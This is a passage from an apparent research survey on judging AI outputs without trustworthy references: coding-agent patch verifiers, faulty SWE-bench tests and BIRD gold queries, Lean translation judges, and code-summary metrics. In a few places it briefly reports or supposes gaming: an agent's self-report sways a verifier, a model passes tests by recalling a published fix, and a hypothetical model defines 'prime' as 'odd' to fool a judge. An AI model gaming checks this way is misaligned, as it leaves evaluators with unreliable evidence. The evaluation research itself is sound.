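*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) compares a reading verifier of this kind with one that runs code. The second verifier is an agent that explores the repository, studies the existing tests, and writes a script with ten new ones. A patch's score is the number of new tests it passes, or 0 if another candidate passes more of the project's existing tests.

The researchers' coding agent made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified.

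| Method of choosing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading the trajectory and patch | 42.8% |
| Running new tests | 43.7% |
| Both combined | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among 26 | 64.4% |

Each verifier alone soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. The tests produced too many ties because, for most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed even before the bug was fixed, and many others failed on the reference patch because they contained errors. For a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were *toxic*, meaning that they passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

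The reading verifier rarely produces ties, but it can be swayed by the agent's account of its work. When the model saw only the patch, not the full trajectory, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. For one wrong patch that it accepted, it gave the most attention to passages in which the agent reported reproducing the issue and handling edge cases. This is only partial evidence of a bias, because a trajectory also contains command results, which are legitimate evidence.

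The combined score adds the two:

score = reading score + number of new tests passed

Only the patches with the n highest reading scores can win. Among these, the winner is the patch with the highest sum of tests passed and reading score. Since reading scores lie between 0 and 1, they decide only between patches that pass the same number of tests. Suppose n is 3, and four patches pass 6, 7, 7 and 8 tests with reading scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. The fourth is excluded, the others score 6.9, 7.6 and 7.8, and the third wins. Without the limit, the fourth would win with 8.1, perhaps because of a toxic test. The limit raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%.

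### Later verifiers

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reading verifier on trajectories from several sources. They had Qwen3-Coder-Max attempt each task 32 times and compared verifiers on those attempts. The comparison included Agentless, an older system that writes tests without exploring the repository, and two verifiers from DeepSWE, one that reads and one that writes tests. Calibration error is the average gap between a verifier's scores and the actual success rate. If patches that score 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the gap for those patches is 0.3.

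| Verifier | Method | Area under the ROC curve | Calibration error | Tasks solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | – | – | – | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Tests | – | – | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym | Reading | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Reading | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| DeepSWE | Tests | – | – | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | Reading | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

The SWE-Gym verifier helped a weak agent a great deal, but a stronger agent did worse with it than with no verifier. Trajectory length is a likely reason. Earlier verifiers that read trajectories accepted about 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of the stronger agent's trajectories fit within that limit. With SWE-RM held to the same limit, the agent solved 67.4% of tasks, compared with 74.4% when SWE-RM could read 256,000 tokens.

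The area under the curve is nearly the same for the three reading verifiers, although their selections differ by up to nine points. This measure pools attempts at all 500 tasks, so recognising easy bugs also raises a verifier's score.

A model that improves selection can still fail as a reward in reinforcement learning. Two early versions of SWE-RM improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. An agent trained with the first as its reward improved steadily, but training collapsed with the second, which was badly calibrated. The best reward combined SWE-RM's score with the test result. With it, the agent solved 54.8% of the tasks in one attempt, compared with 51.8% when the reward came from the tests alone.

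General models can verify patches without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) show a model two trajectories and ask it to score each from 1 to 20. They then average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives 15 a probability of 0.6 and 18 a probability of 0.4, the average is 16.2. If the second score is 10 instead of 18, the average is 13, although 15 is the most likely score in both cases. This removes many of the ties that also weaken language models as judges of translations.

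In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, writes eight patches per task. Several model calls reject patches that look wrong, further calls compare the rest in pairs, and the patch with the most wins is the answer.

The last column below is the gain from selection divided by the gain that perfect selection would bring.

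| Verifier | Attempts | Average or single attempt | Selected patch | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| R2E-Gym, combined | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 3, from different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

The best of Kwok and colleagues' three models solved 76.8% by itself, so selection added only 1.4 points, or seven tasks. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment, none of the eight patches passed in 89% of the remaining failures, and sixteen attempts raised the limit only to 79.2%. Letting the verifier see the repository also helped, raising the result from 67.0% to 69.6% on patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B.

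Newer models have surpassed all these absolute scores. GPT-5.4 nano solves more tasks in one attempt than R2E-Gym's agent did with 26 attempts and two verifiers, and according to *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passes the tests on 85.0% of tasks without any selection. The explanations for the plateaus may still hold, but none of the studies above repeats the R2E-Gym comparison with models this strong.

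*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that searches the repository without running anything. On a balanced set of patches, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4, 0.67 for DeepSWE's reading verifier, 0.64 for R2E-Gym's and 0.61 for SWE-Gym's. But Dockerless and GPT-5.4 also received the reference patch, so they are not reference-free and couldn't choose a fix for a new bug, which has no reference patch. They suit training, where reference patches exist. An agent trained on Dockerless's scores solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as one trained on real test results (62.4%).

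### Tests that accept wrong patches

In all these figures, a patch counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looks for more such patches by strengthening the tests. It first adds tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests don't run. A model then writes plausible but wrong patches that still pass, and writes more tests to reject them.

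*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (20%) that had passed before. Stronger tests can be wrong too. The SWE-ABS team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on behaviour specific to the reference patch, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) re-examined 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework. Of the 60 that passed the old tests but failed the new ones, eight were correct. Most of these eight failed because a test required a detail that the bug report didn't mention, such as the name of a helper function. Of the 30 that passed both, three were wrong on an input that no test covered. If the eight-in-60 rate held for all the rejected patches, the share of wrong patches would fall from 20% to about 17%.

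Stricter standards reject more patches. *SWE-Proof* describes a search for inputs on which Claude Opus 4.8's patches behave differently from the reference patches. The search reduced the share of tasks with passing patches from 85.0% to 58.2%. Some of the differences may be harmless, because a bug report doesn't specify the right behaviour for every input.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers also consider qualities that tests don't measure, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

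### Tests that reject correct patches

SWE-bench Verified was created because tests can also reject valid solutions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that reviewers flagged 61.1% of the sampled SWE-bench tasks for tests that might do this and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The Verified set contains the 500 tasks that passed the review.

Even these have faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

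- In 35.5%, the tests insist on a particular implementation. One task asks for a tool to recognise Python's type hints, but its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A correct patch with any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description omits. One developer fix dealt with three bugs in a single function, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.
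- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

These percentages apply only to the hard tasks, but 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter name that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for. A model can therefore pass a faulty test by remembering the published fix.

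OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with larger changes, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit by AI agents and a researcher found faults in 27.4% of the set's 731 public tasks, and that human engineers found faults in 34.1%. Some tests were again too strict and others too weak. The engineers judged the tests too weak for 9.4% of the tasks, while the audit with agents put this at 4.1%.

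### Verifiers built on faulty labels

The training labels for the verifiers of SWE-Gym, SWE-RM and Dockerless came from the same kind of tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 of SWE-Gym's tasks and confirms each suspected fault by running code. One repair is to add a missing requirement to the task description, but only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the team's checks.

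Faulty labels limit the score a verifier can reach. Suppose a perfect verifier gives every correct patch a score of 1 and every wrong one 0. If 20% of the patches that pass the tests are wrong, and all those that fail are wrong, the area under its ROC curve is 0.90, because a fifth of the patches labeled correct tie with those labeled wrong. If 10% of the failing patches are also mislabeled, the area falls to 0.85. Dockerless's 0.81 may therefore be closer to the attainable maximum than it looks, though the real error rates in its test set are unknown.

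The limits on selection are doubtful for the same reason. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found no passing patch for about 21% of the tasks, and at least 16% have faulty tests or descriptions. Many of the apparent failures may therefore be correct patches that the tests rejected. The experiment doesn't show how many tasks are in both groups.

When a verifier trains on labels from tests, random labelling errors partly cancel, but if the tests are biased towards the reference patch, the verifier can learn to penalise correct alternatives. SWE-RM runs no tests when it scores a patch, but its training labels come from tests, so it can inherit this bias. More trajectories labelled with the same tests wouldn't remove it.

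Some newer benchmarks check the tests before using them as the standard. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which evaluates tests written by models, kept 461 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks after a language model audited them and humans reviewed the results. For *Multi-step SWE*, experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and the tests compare results with behaviour recorded from the original software. Such checks can remove many bad labels, but small gains from a verifier still need careful interpretation. Kwok and colleagues' gain of seven tasks is far smaller than the number with known faults, 82.

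## Database queries, formal statements and code summaries

Hidden tests serve as an imperfect reference for a patch. Benchmarks also have references for database queries, formal theorem statements and code summaries, but these are often worse, and real users usually have none. Even without a reference, a program can check some properties of each kind of output exactly, which leaves less for people or models to judge.

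| Output | Source | Usual reference | Exact checks without a reference | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | A question and a database | A gold query | Does it run? Do two queries always give the same result? | Does it answer the question? |
| Formal statement | A theorem in ordinary language | An expert's formal version | Does it type-check? | Does it state the same theorem? |
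| Code summary | A program | The developer's comment | Does code written from the summary behave like the original? | Is it clear and useful to its reader? |

Exact checks should come first because they take little compute and their results don't vary between judges. For the 2026 translation references, for example, programs checked the language and markup.

### Queries that match by chance

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a shop has a table of orders, the question is "How many customers ordered in 2025?", and a model could write either of these queries:

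```sql
SELECT COUNT(cust_id) FROM orders WHERE year = 2025
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT cust_id) FROM orders WHERE year = 2025
```

The first counts orders and the second counts customers, so only the second answers the question. Both run without an error.

The usual measure for generated database queries, *execution accuracy*, runs the output and the gold query on a test database and accepts the output if both return the same rows. Suppose the gold query counts the customers who ordered in 2025, but the output counts the orders. If three customers placed one order each, both queries return 3 and the wrong output passes. If one of the three had ordered twice, the output would return 4 and fail.

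*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed test database with a search for a database on which the two queries return different results. The tool describes a small database with unknown values, adds the condition that the results differ, and passes the problem to a solver. For example, if one query selects rows with `id > 1` and the other selects rows with `id > 2`, the solver finds a database with a single row whose id is 2, which only the first query returns. The tool limits the size of the database because no program can decide in general whether two queries are equivalent.

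They applied the search to ten systems on BIRD, the most widely used test set, and the systems' accuracy fell by 11.3 to 14.2 percentage points. BIRD has 12,751 questions with gold queries for 95 databases, according to its home page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

Systems lost some points because the gold query was wrong or the question was ambiguous. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal test value, where "-" and "+-" count as normal. The gold query's condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes only "-". All ten systems wrote queries that differ from it. In another case, the gold query counts examinations and a system's query counts patients, and Klopfenstein and colleagues consider the question ambiguous enough to allow both.

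### Wrong gold queries

Estimates of the share of faulty examples in BIRD's development data vary widely. Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, cite an audit that found errors in 6.9% of the gold queries. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports correcting 412 of the 1,534 examples (27%). Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD's Mini-Dev subset (52.8%), where an earlier audit had found 161. They also found faults in 76 of 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder set.

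The audits differ in what they count as faults. Jin and colleagues include questions with several reasonable readings, which make up 30% of the faulty Mini-Dev examples. They also searched more thoroughly, using an AI agent to run trial queries on each database before experts made the final decisions. The most common fault, in 58% of the faulty examples, was a misunderstanding of the data. For instance, one database spreads an event's budget over several rows, and some gold queries don't add them up. Other gold queries include the end points of a range that the question excludes, or answer questions about grades 1 to 12 with "K-12" enrolment, which includes kindergarten.

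To measure the effect, Jin and colleagues corrected the 48 faulty examples in a random sample of 100 and reran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to joint first, while the system that had been first fell to seventh. The rankings before and after the corrections had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32. With 100 questions, chance explains some of the smaller moves, but not a gain of 19 points. BIRD (2025) has since released a development set with corrected questions and queries.

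### Judging a query against the question

A judge that reads the question avoids the gold query's mistakes. Pei and colleagues tested this on 585 generated queries for which two experts had independently reached the same verdict. In ROSE, their method, a reasoning model first decides whether the query answers the question, using the database but not the gold query. In a second call, a model sees the gold query and decides whether it gives a good reason to overturn the first verdict. It can also conclude that the gold query is wrong or the question ambiguous.

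The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy and F1. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Correct queries rejected (of 426) | Wrong queries accepted (of 159) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 255 | 3 | 0.26 |
| First judge only | 26 | 59 | 0.61 |
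| Both steps | 39 | 9 | 0.80 |

Execution accuracy rejected 60% of the correct queries, while the judge without the gold query accepted 37% of the wrong ones. Treating the gold query as evidence rather than as the standard removed most errors of both kinds. Execution accuracy probably makes fewer errors on ordinary data. It accepted only 30% of these queries, but the systems that wrote them usually pass on about 50% to 70% of BIRD questions, so the sample seems to contain unusually many disputed cases. The judge without the gold query runs only when a query's result differs from the gold query's, so its results in the middle row are probably not entirely reference-free.

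The choice of measure changes which systems look best. On Mini-Dev, GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution accuracy and 88.9% by ROSE, while CSC-SQL, a system trained for this task, scored 71.5% and 78.3%. Pei and colleagues attribute the difference partly to training, which teaches a model the habits of a dataset's annotators.

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared judges with signals that take less compute and need no gold query. GPT-4o mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and each signal scored the most frequent query, which was correct 45% of the time. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

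| Signal | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Share of the eight queries with the same result | 0.61 |
| Share of the eight queries with the same text | 0.68 |
| Probability of the query's text | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.82 |

A query that runs can still be wrong, so checking whether queries run filters out broken ones but can't rank the rest. Agreement on results is also a much weaker signal for queries than for programs, where such measures reached 0.8 on contest problems. This is probably because one database is a single test input, on which different queries often give the same result.

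Combining two judges helped because they made different mistakes. The system got 55% of its answers wrong when it answered every question. At one setting, when it used the combined score to choose which questions to answer, it answered 27% of them and still got 24% of those answers wrong.

Richardson also trained smaller models as verifiers. They scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training but only 0.66 to 0.67 on new ones. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.64 on BIRD for a small scorer that shows which features led to its verdict, compared with 0.58 for a trained reward model with 7 billion parameters.

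As with patches, faulty labels limit these figures, because Richardson's labels come from execution accuracy. If a quarter of the queries labelled wrong are actually right, and a tenth of those labelled right are actually wrong, a perfect judge would score only 0.825, about what the two combined judges reached.

### Proving that two queries agree

*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) has a model translate the question into two queries, one written for speed and one for readability. It then tries to prove that both return the same rows on every database with the given tables and columns, which is a stronger form of agreement than matching results on a single database. It uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. If the proof fails, the tool searches for a small database on which the queries differ.

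For the shop's question, it would find that the two queries return different results when one customer has two orders, so at least one query must be wrong. The user can also supply facts about the data, such as that an order's total equals quantity times price, and the proof then holds for all databases where these facts are true. Relations weaker than equivalence also help. For example, a query for everyone aged 18 or over should return everyone that a query for eligible voters returns.

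A proof of agreement has the same weakness as agreement between programs. If both translations misread "customers" as "orders", they are equivalent but both wrong. SeQLean also ignores repeated rows, so it treats a query that lists each city once as equal to one that lists the city for every customer.

### Formal statements that type-check

Mathematicians use Lean to state theorems so precisely that a program can check the proofs. Models now translate theorems from ordinary language into Lean, a task called *autoformalisation*. Take the sentence "If a real number is greater than 1, its square is greater than the number itself." Here are two translations, without their proofs:

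```lean
theorem A (x : ℝ) (h : x > 1) : x ^ 2 > x
theorem B (x : ℕ) (h : x > 1) : x ^ 2 > x
```

Lean accepts both, but ℕ stands for the natural numbers, so theorem B doesn't cover 1.5. Proving theorem B wouldn't reveal the mistake, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement and not the English sentence.

Researchers therefore have language models compare the two versions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the prompt for one such judge, which sees the English statement, the Lean code and whether the code compiles, and grades the translation from 0 to 10. A translation counts as faithful only if it compiles and gets at least 9. The judge must ignore the proof but watch for supporting definitions that only make the theorem appear to match. For example, a model could define "prime" as "odd" and then write a statement about primes that looks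 right. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a judge that may also answer "uncertain" if context or definitions are missing.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures how often formal translations compile but have the wrong meaning. It tests 227 university-level statements and accepts a translation if it compiles and two judges from different model families both approve it. For an agent that could use Lean and other tools, 87.2% of translations compiled, but only 57.7% also passed the judges. Human reviewers checked the translations that compiled but were rejected and confirmed errors in most of them. These confirmed errors made up 23.8% of all the agent's translations, compared with the 12.8% that didn't compile. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in compile rate, but nearly half of the additional translations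 that compiled didn't pass the judges.

The other 5.7 points were correct translations that the judges rejected. They make up at least 9% of the agent's correct translations, since the judges accepted 57.7% of all its translations. Requiring two approvals makes wrong rejections more likely, because one mistaken judge is enough to reject a translation.

False alarms matter more as translators improve. Suppose the judges catch every error but wrongly reject 9% of correct translations. In 1,000 translations, a system with 300 errors gets 300 justified rejections and 63 unjustified ones, while a system with 7 errors gets 7 justified and 89 unjustified. *Beyond Compilation* reports this pattern for two models, where a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of 54 rejected translations. For such models, the measured gap mostly reflects the judges' false alarms. The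 review covered only rejections, so it doesn't show how many wrong translations both judges accepted.

### Translating back

Another check is to have a model translate the output back into ordinary language without seeing the source, and then compare the two. For theorem B, the model should write "If a natural number is greater than 1, its square is greater than the number itself", and the mismatch with "real number" in the source is easy to spot. *GBV-SQL* (2025) applies this back-translation to database queries. The wrong query in the shop example would become "How many orders were there in 2025?", which is clearly not the original question.

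Back-translation lets a person who can't read Lean or SQL check the output by comparing two English sentences. The check fails if the back-translation hides the error. A model might write "a number greater than 1" for theorem B, which fits both versions, or describe a familiar theorem instead of the actual statement. Explanations of code hide small mistakes in the same way, as CoCoA's errors with `<` and `<=` showed. A bad back-translation can also make a correct statement look wrong.

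This round-trip translation ends in ordinary language, so the final comparison still needs judgement. With code summaries, the round trip can start and end in a formal language, which allows an exact comparison.

### References and judges for code summaries

For a code summary, the program is the source and the text is the output. The usual reference is the comment that the program's developer wrote. If that comment is "Return the median of a list of numbers.", the wrong summary "Return the mean of a list of numbers." gets a BLEU score of 66 out of 100, and a correct summary in different words would score much lower.

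Developers' comments can also be poor. *Context Matters* (Petrachini, de França and Araújo, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rank the developer's comment against two generated summaries of the same function. The comment ranked first in 42% to 53% of cases against GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2, but in fewer than 10% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rankings are uncertain, because the researchers checked only 20 examples and disagreed with each other on many of them. Even so, a metric that scores summaries by their closeness to the comment is unlikely to give higher scores to those that improve on it.

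Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, tested the simplest alternative, asking a language model for a rating. The table gives Spearman's correlation with human ratings of overall quality. The embedding model turns the summary and the reference into vectors and compares them.

| Scorer | Uses a reference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.21 |
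| BLEU | Yes | 0.28 |
| METEOR | Yes | 0.31 |
| Best embedding model | Yes | 0.43 |
| Claude | Yes | 0.47 |
| Claude | No | 0.46 |

The reference made almost no difference to Claude's scoring, although in translation it often helps. This is plausible because a model can read the code directly, and many of the references are unreviewed comments from GitHub. Claude's lead over the embedding model is not statistically significant, and the embedding model costs about 12,000 times less per summary. Claude gave 92.7% of its own summaries the highest possible rating. Robinson and Kummerfeld therefore recommend using both kinds of scorer together.

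Some test sets make judges look better than they are. Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, planted errors in short descriptions of database programs. Three language models separated faulty descriptions from sound ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.81 to 0.89, but a rule that used only the description's length reached 0.88. The models also named the right type of error in 84% to 92% of the faulty descriptions, which a length rule can't do.

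### Describing the code and writing it again

*Round-trip correctness* replaces the judge's opinion with a test. A model writes new code from the summary, and a program compares its behaviour with the original's. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, define a summary's correctness as

C = (number of test inputs on which both programs give the same output) / (number of test inputs).

A tool generates the inputs automatically, so the method needs neither a reference summary nor a test suite.

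The faulty median function returns the wrong element for lists of even length. From the summary "returns the median of a list of numbers", a model would write a correct function. If half of the test lists have even length, the two programs agree on about half of the inputs, so C is about 0.5. A function written from the summary "sorts the list and returns the element at position `len(xs) // 2`" has the same fault as the original, so that summary gets 1. This is the right result if a summary should describe what the code does, but a reader who wants to know the code's purpose may prefer the first summary.

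SONAR has three other scores. *Abstraction* measures how much nine regenerated programs differ from one another, since a summary that leaves out implementation details allows more variety. *Conciseness* measures how far a model can shorten the summary without changing the behaviour of the regenerated code. *Fluency* is the inverse of perplexity. The second median summary would score lower on abstraction than the first because it specifies how to write the function.

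Dristi and Dwyer compared pairs of summaries of the same code and kept the 84 pairs where they agreed on which summary was more correct. SONAR gave that summary the higher score in 96% of the pairs, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is probably unfair to Claude and Gemini, because each rated one summary at a time and a tie counted as a miss, so a model that gives most summaries the top mark would do badly. Asking them to choose between the two summaries would be a better test.

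The main experiment tests whether the scores predict how useful a summary is to another model. Three models did each task from the summary, and the table gives the average Spearman correlation between each score and the models' success.

| Task | SONAR correctness | BLEU | Best reference-based metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fast version of the program | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Write the program in Java | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
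| Write tests for the program | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Find the matching Java program | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

SONAR's correctness score is by far the best predictor on the first three tasks. But the first two are close to what the score measures, because the tasks and the score both have a model write code from the summary and a program check its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the code for the score and was also one of the three models doing the tasks. Writing tests is more independent of the score, so its 0.41 is better evidence. For finding a matching program, abstraction was the best predictor (0.18). Conciseness and fluency, which human readers value, had little bearing on how well the models did.

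Round-trip scores can also be misleading. SONAR gives the code-writing model the function's name and parameters as well as the summary. A function called `median` is easy to write from its name alone, so an empty summary could get a high score. Renaming the function first would reduce this problem. A weak code-writing model can cause the opposite error, giving an accurate summary a low score because the model fails to reproduce the function's behaviour.

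### Confidence scores for old business code

The round trip needs code that can run on its own, which is often not true of old business systems. Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, address programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use, often without documentation. Their method combines three signals:

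- **Agreement.** Three models summarise the same code, and a judge compares two of the summaries with the third.
- **Perplexity.** The lower the summary's perplexity for the model that wrote it, the higher the confidence.
- **Coverage.** A judge rates from 1 to 5 how much of the code's logic the summary describes. The method doubles the average of three ratings and multiplies the confidence by a tenth of the result. A confidence of 8.5 with a coverage of 4 out of 10 becomes 3.4.

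The experiment tested only perplexity and coverage. Experts accepted 16 of the 17 high-confidence summaries, 6 of the 10 medium-confidence ones and none of the 3 low-confidence ones. Accepting all 30 unchecked would have been right 73% of the time.

This is weak support for publishing high-confidence summaries without review. If the true acceptance rate were 80%, at least 16 of 17 summaries would still be acceptable about one time in eight. The paper describes 100 pieces of code, but its results add up to 30. In one case, the paper gives a confidence of 5.5 for a perplexity of 7.8 and a coverage of 7.0, but its formulas give 0.7. The researchers didn't compare their method with BLEU, although they could have used the reference summaries that the experts wrote for the test.
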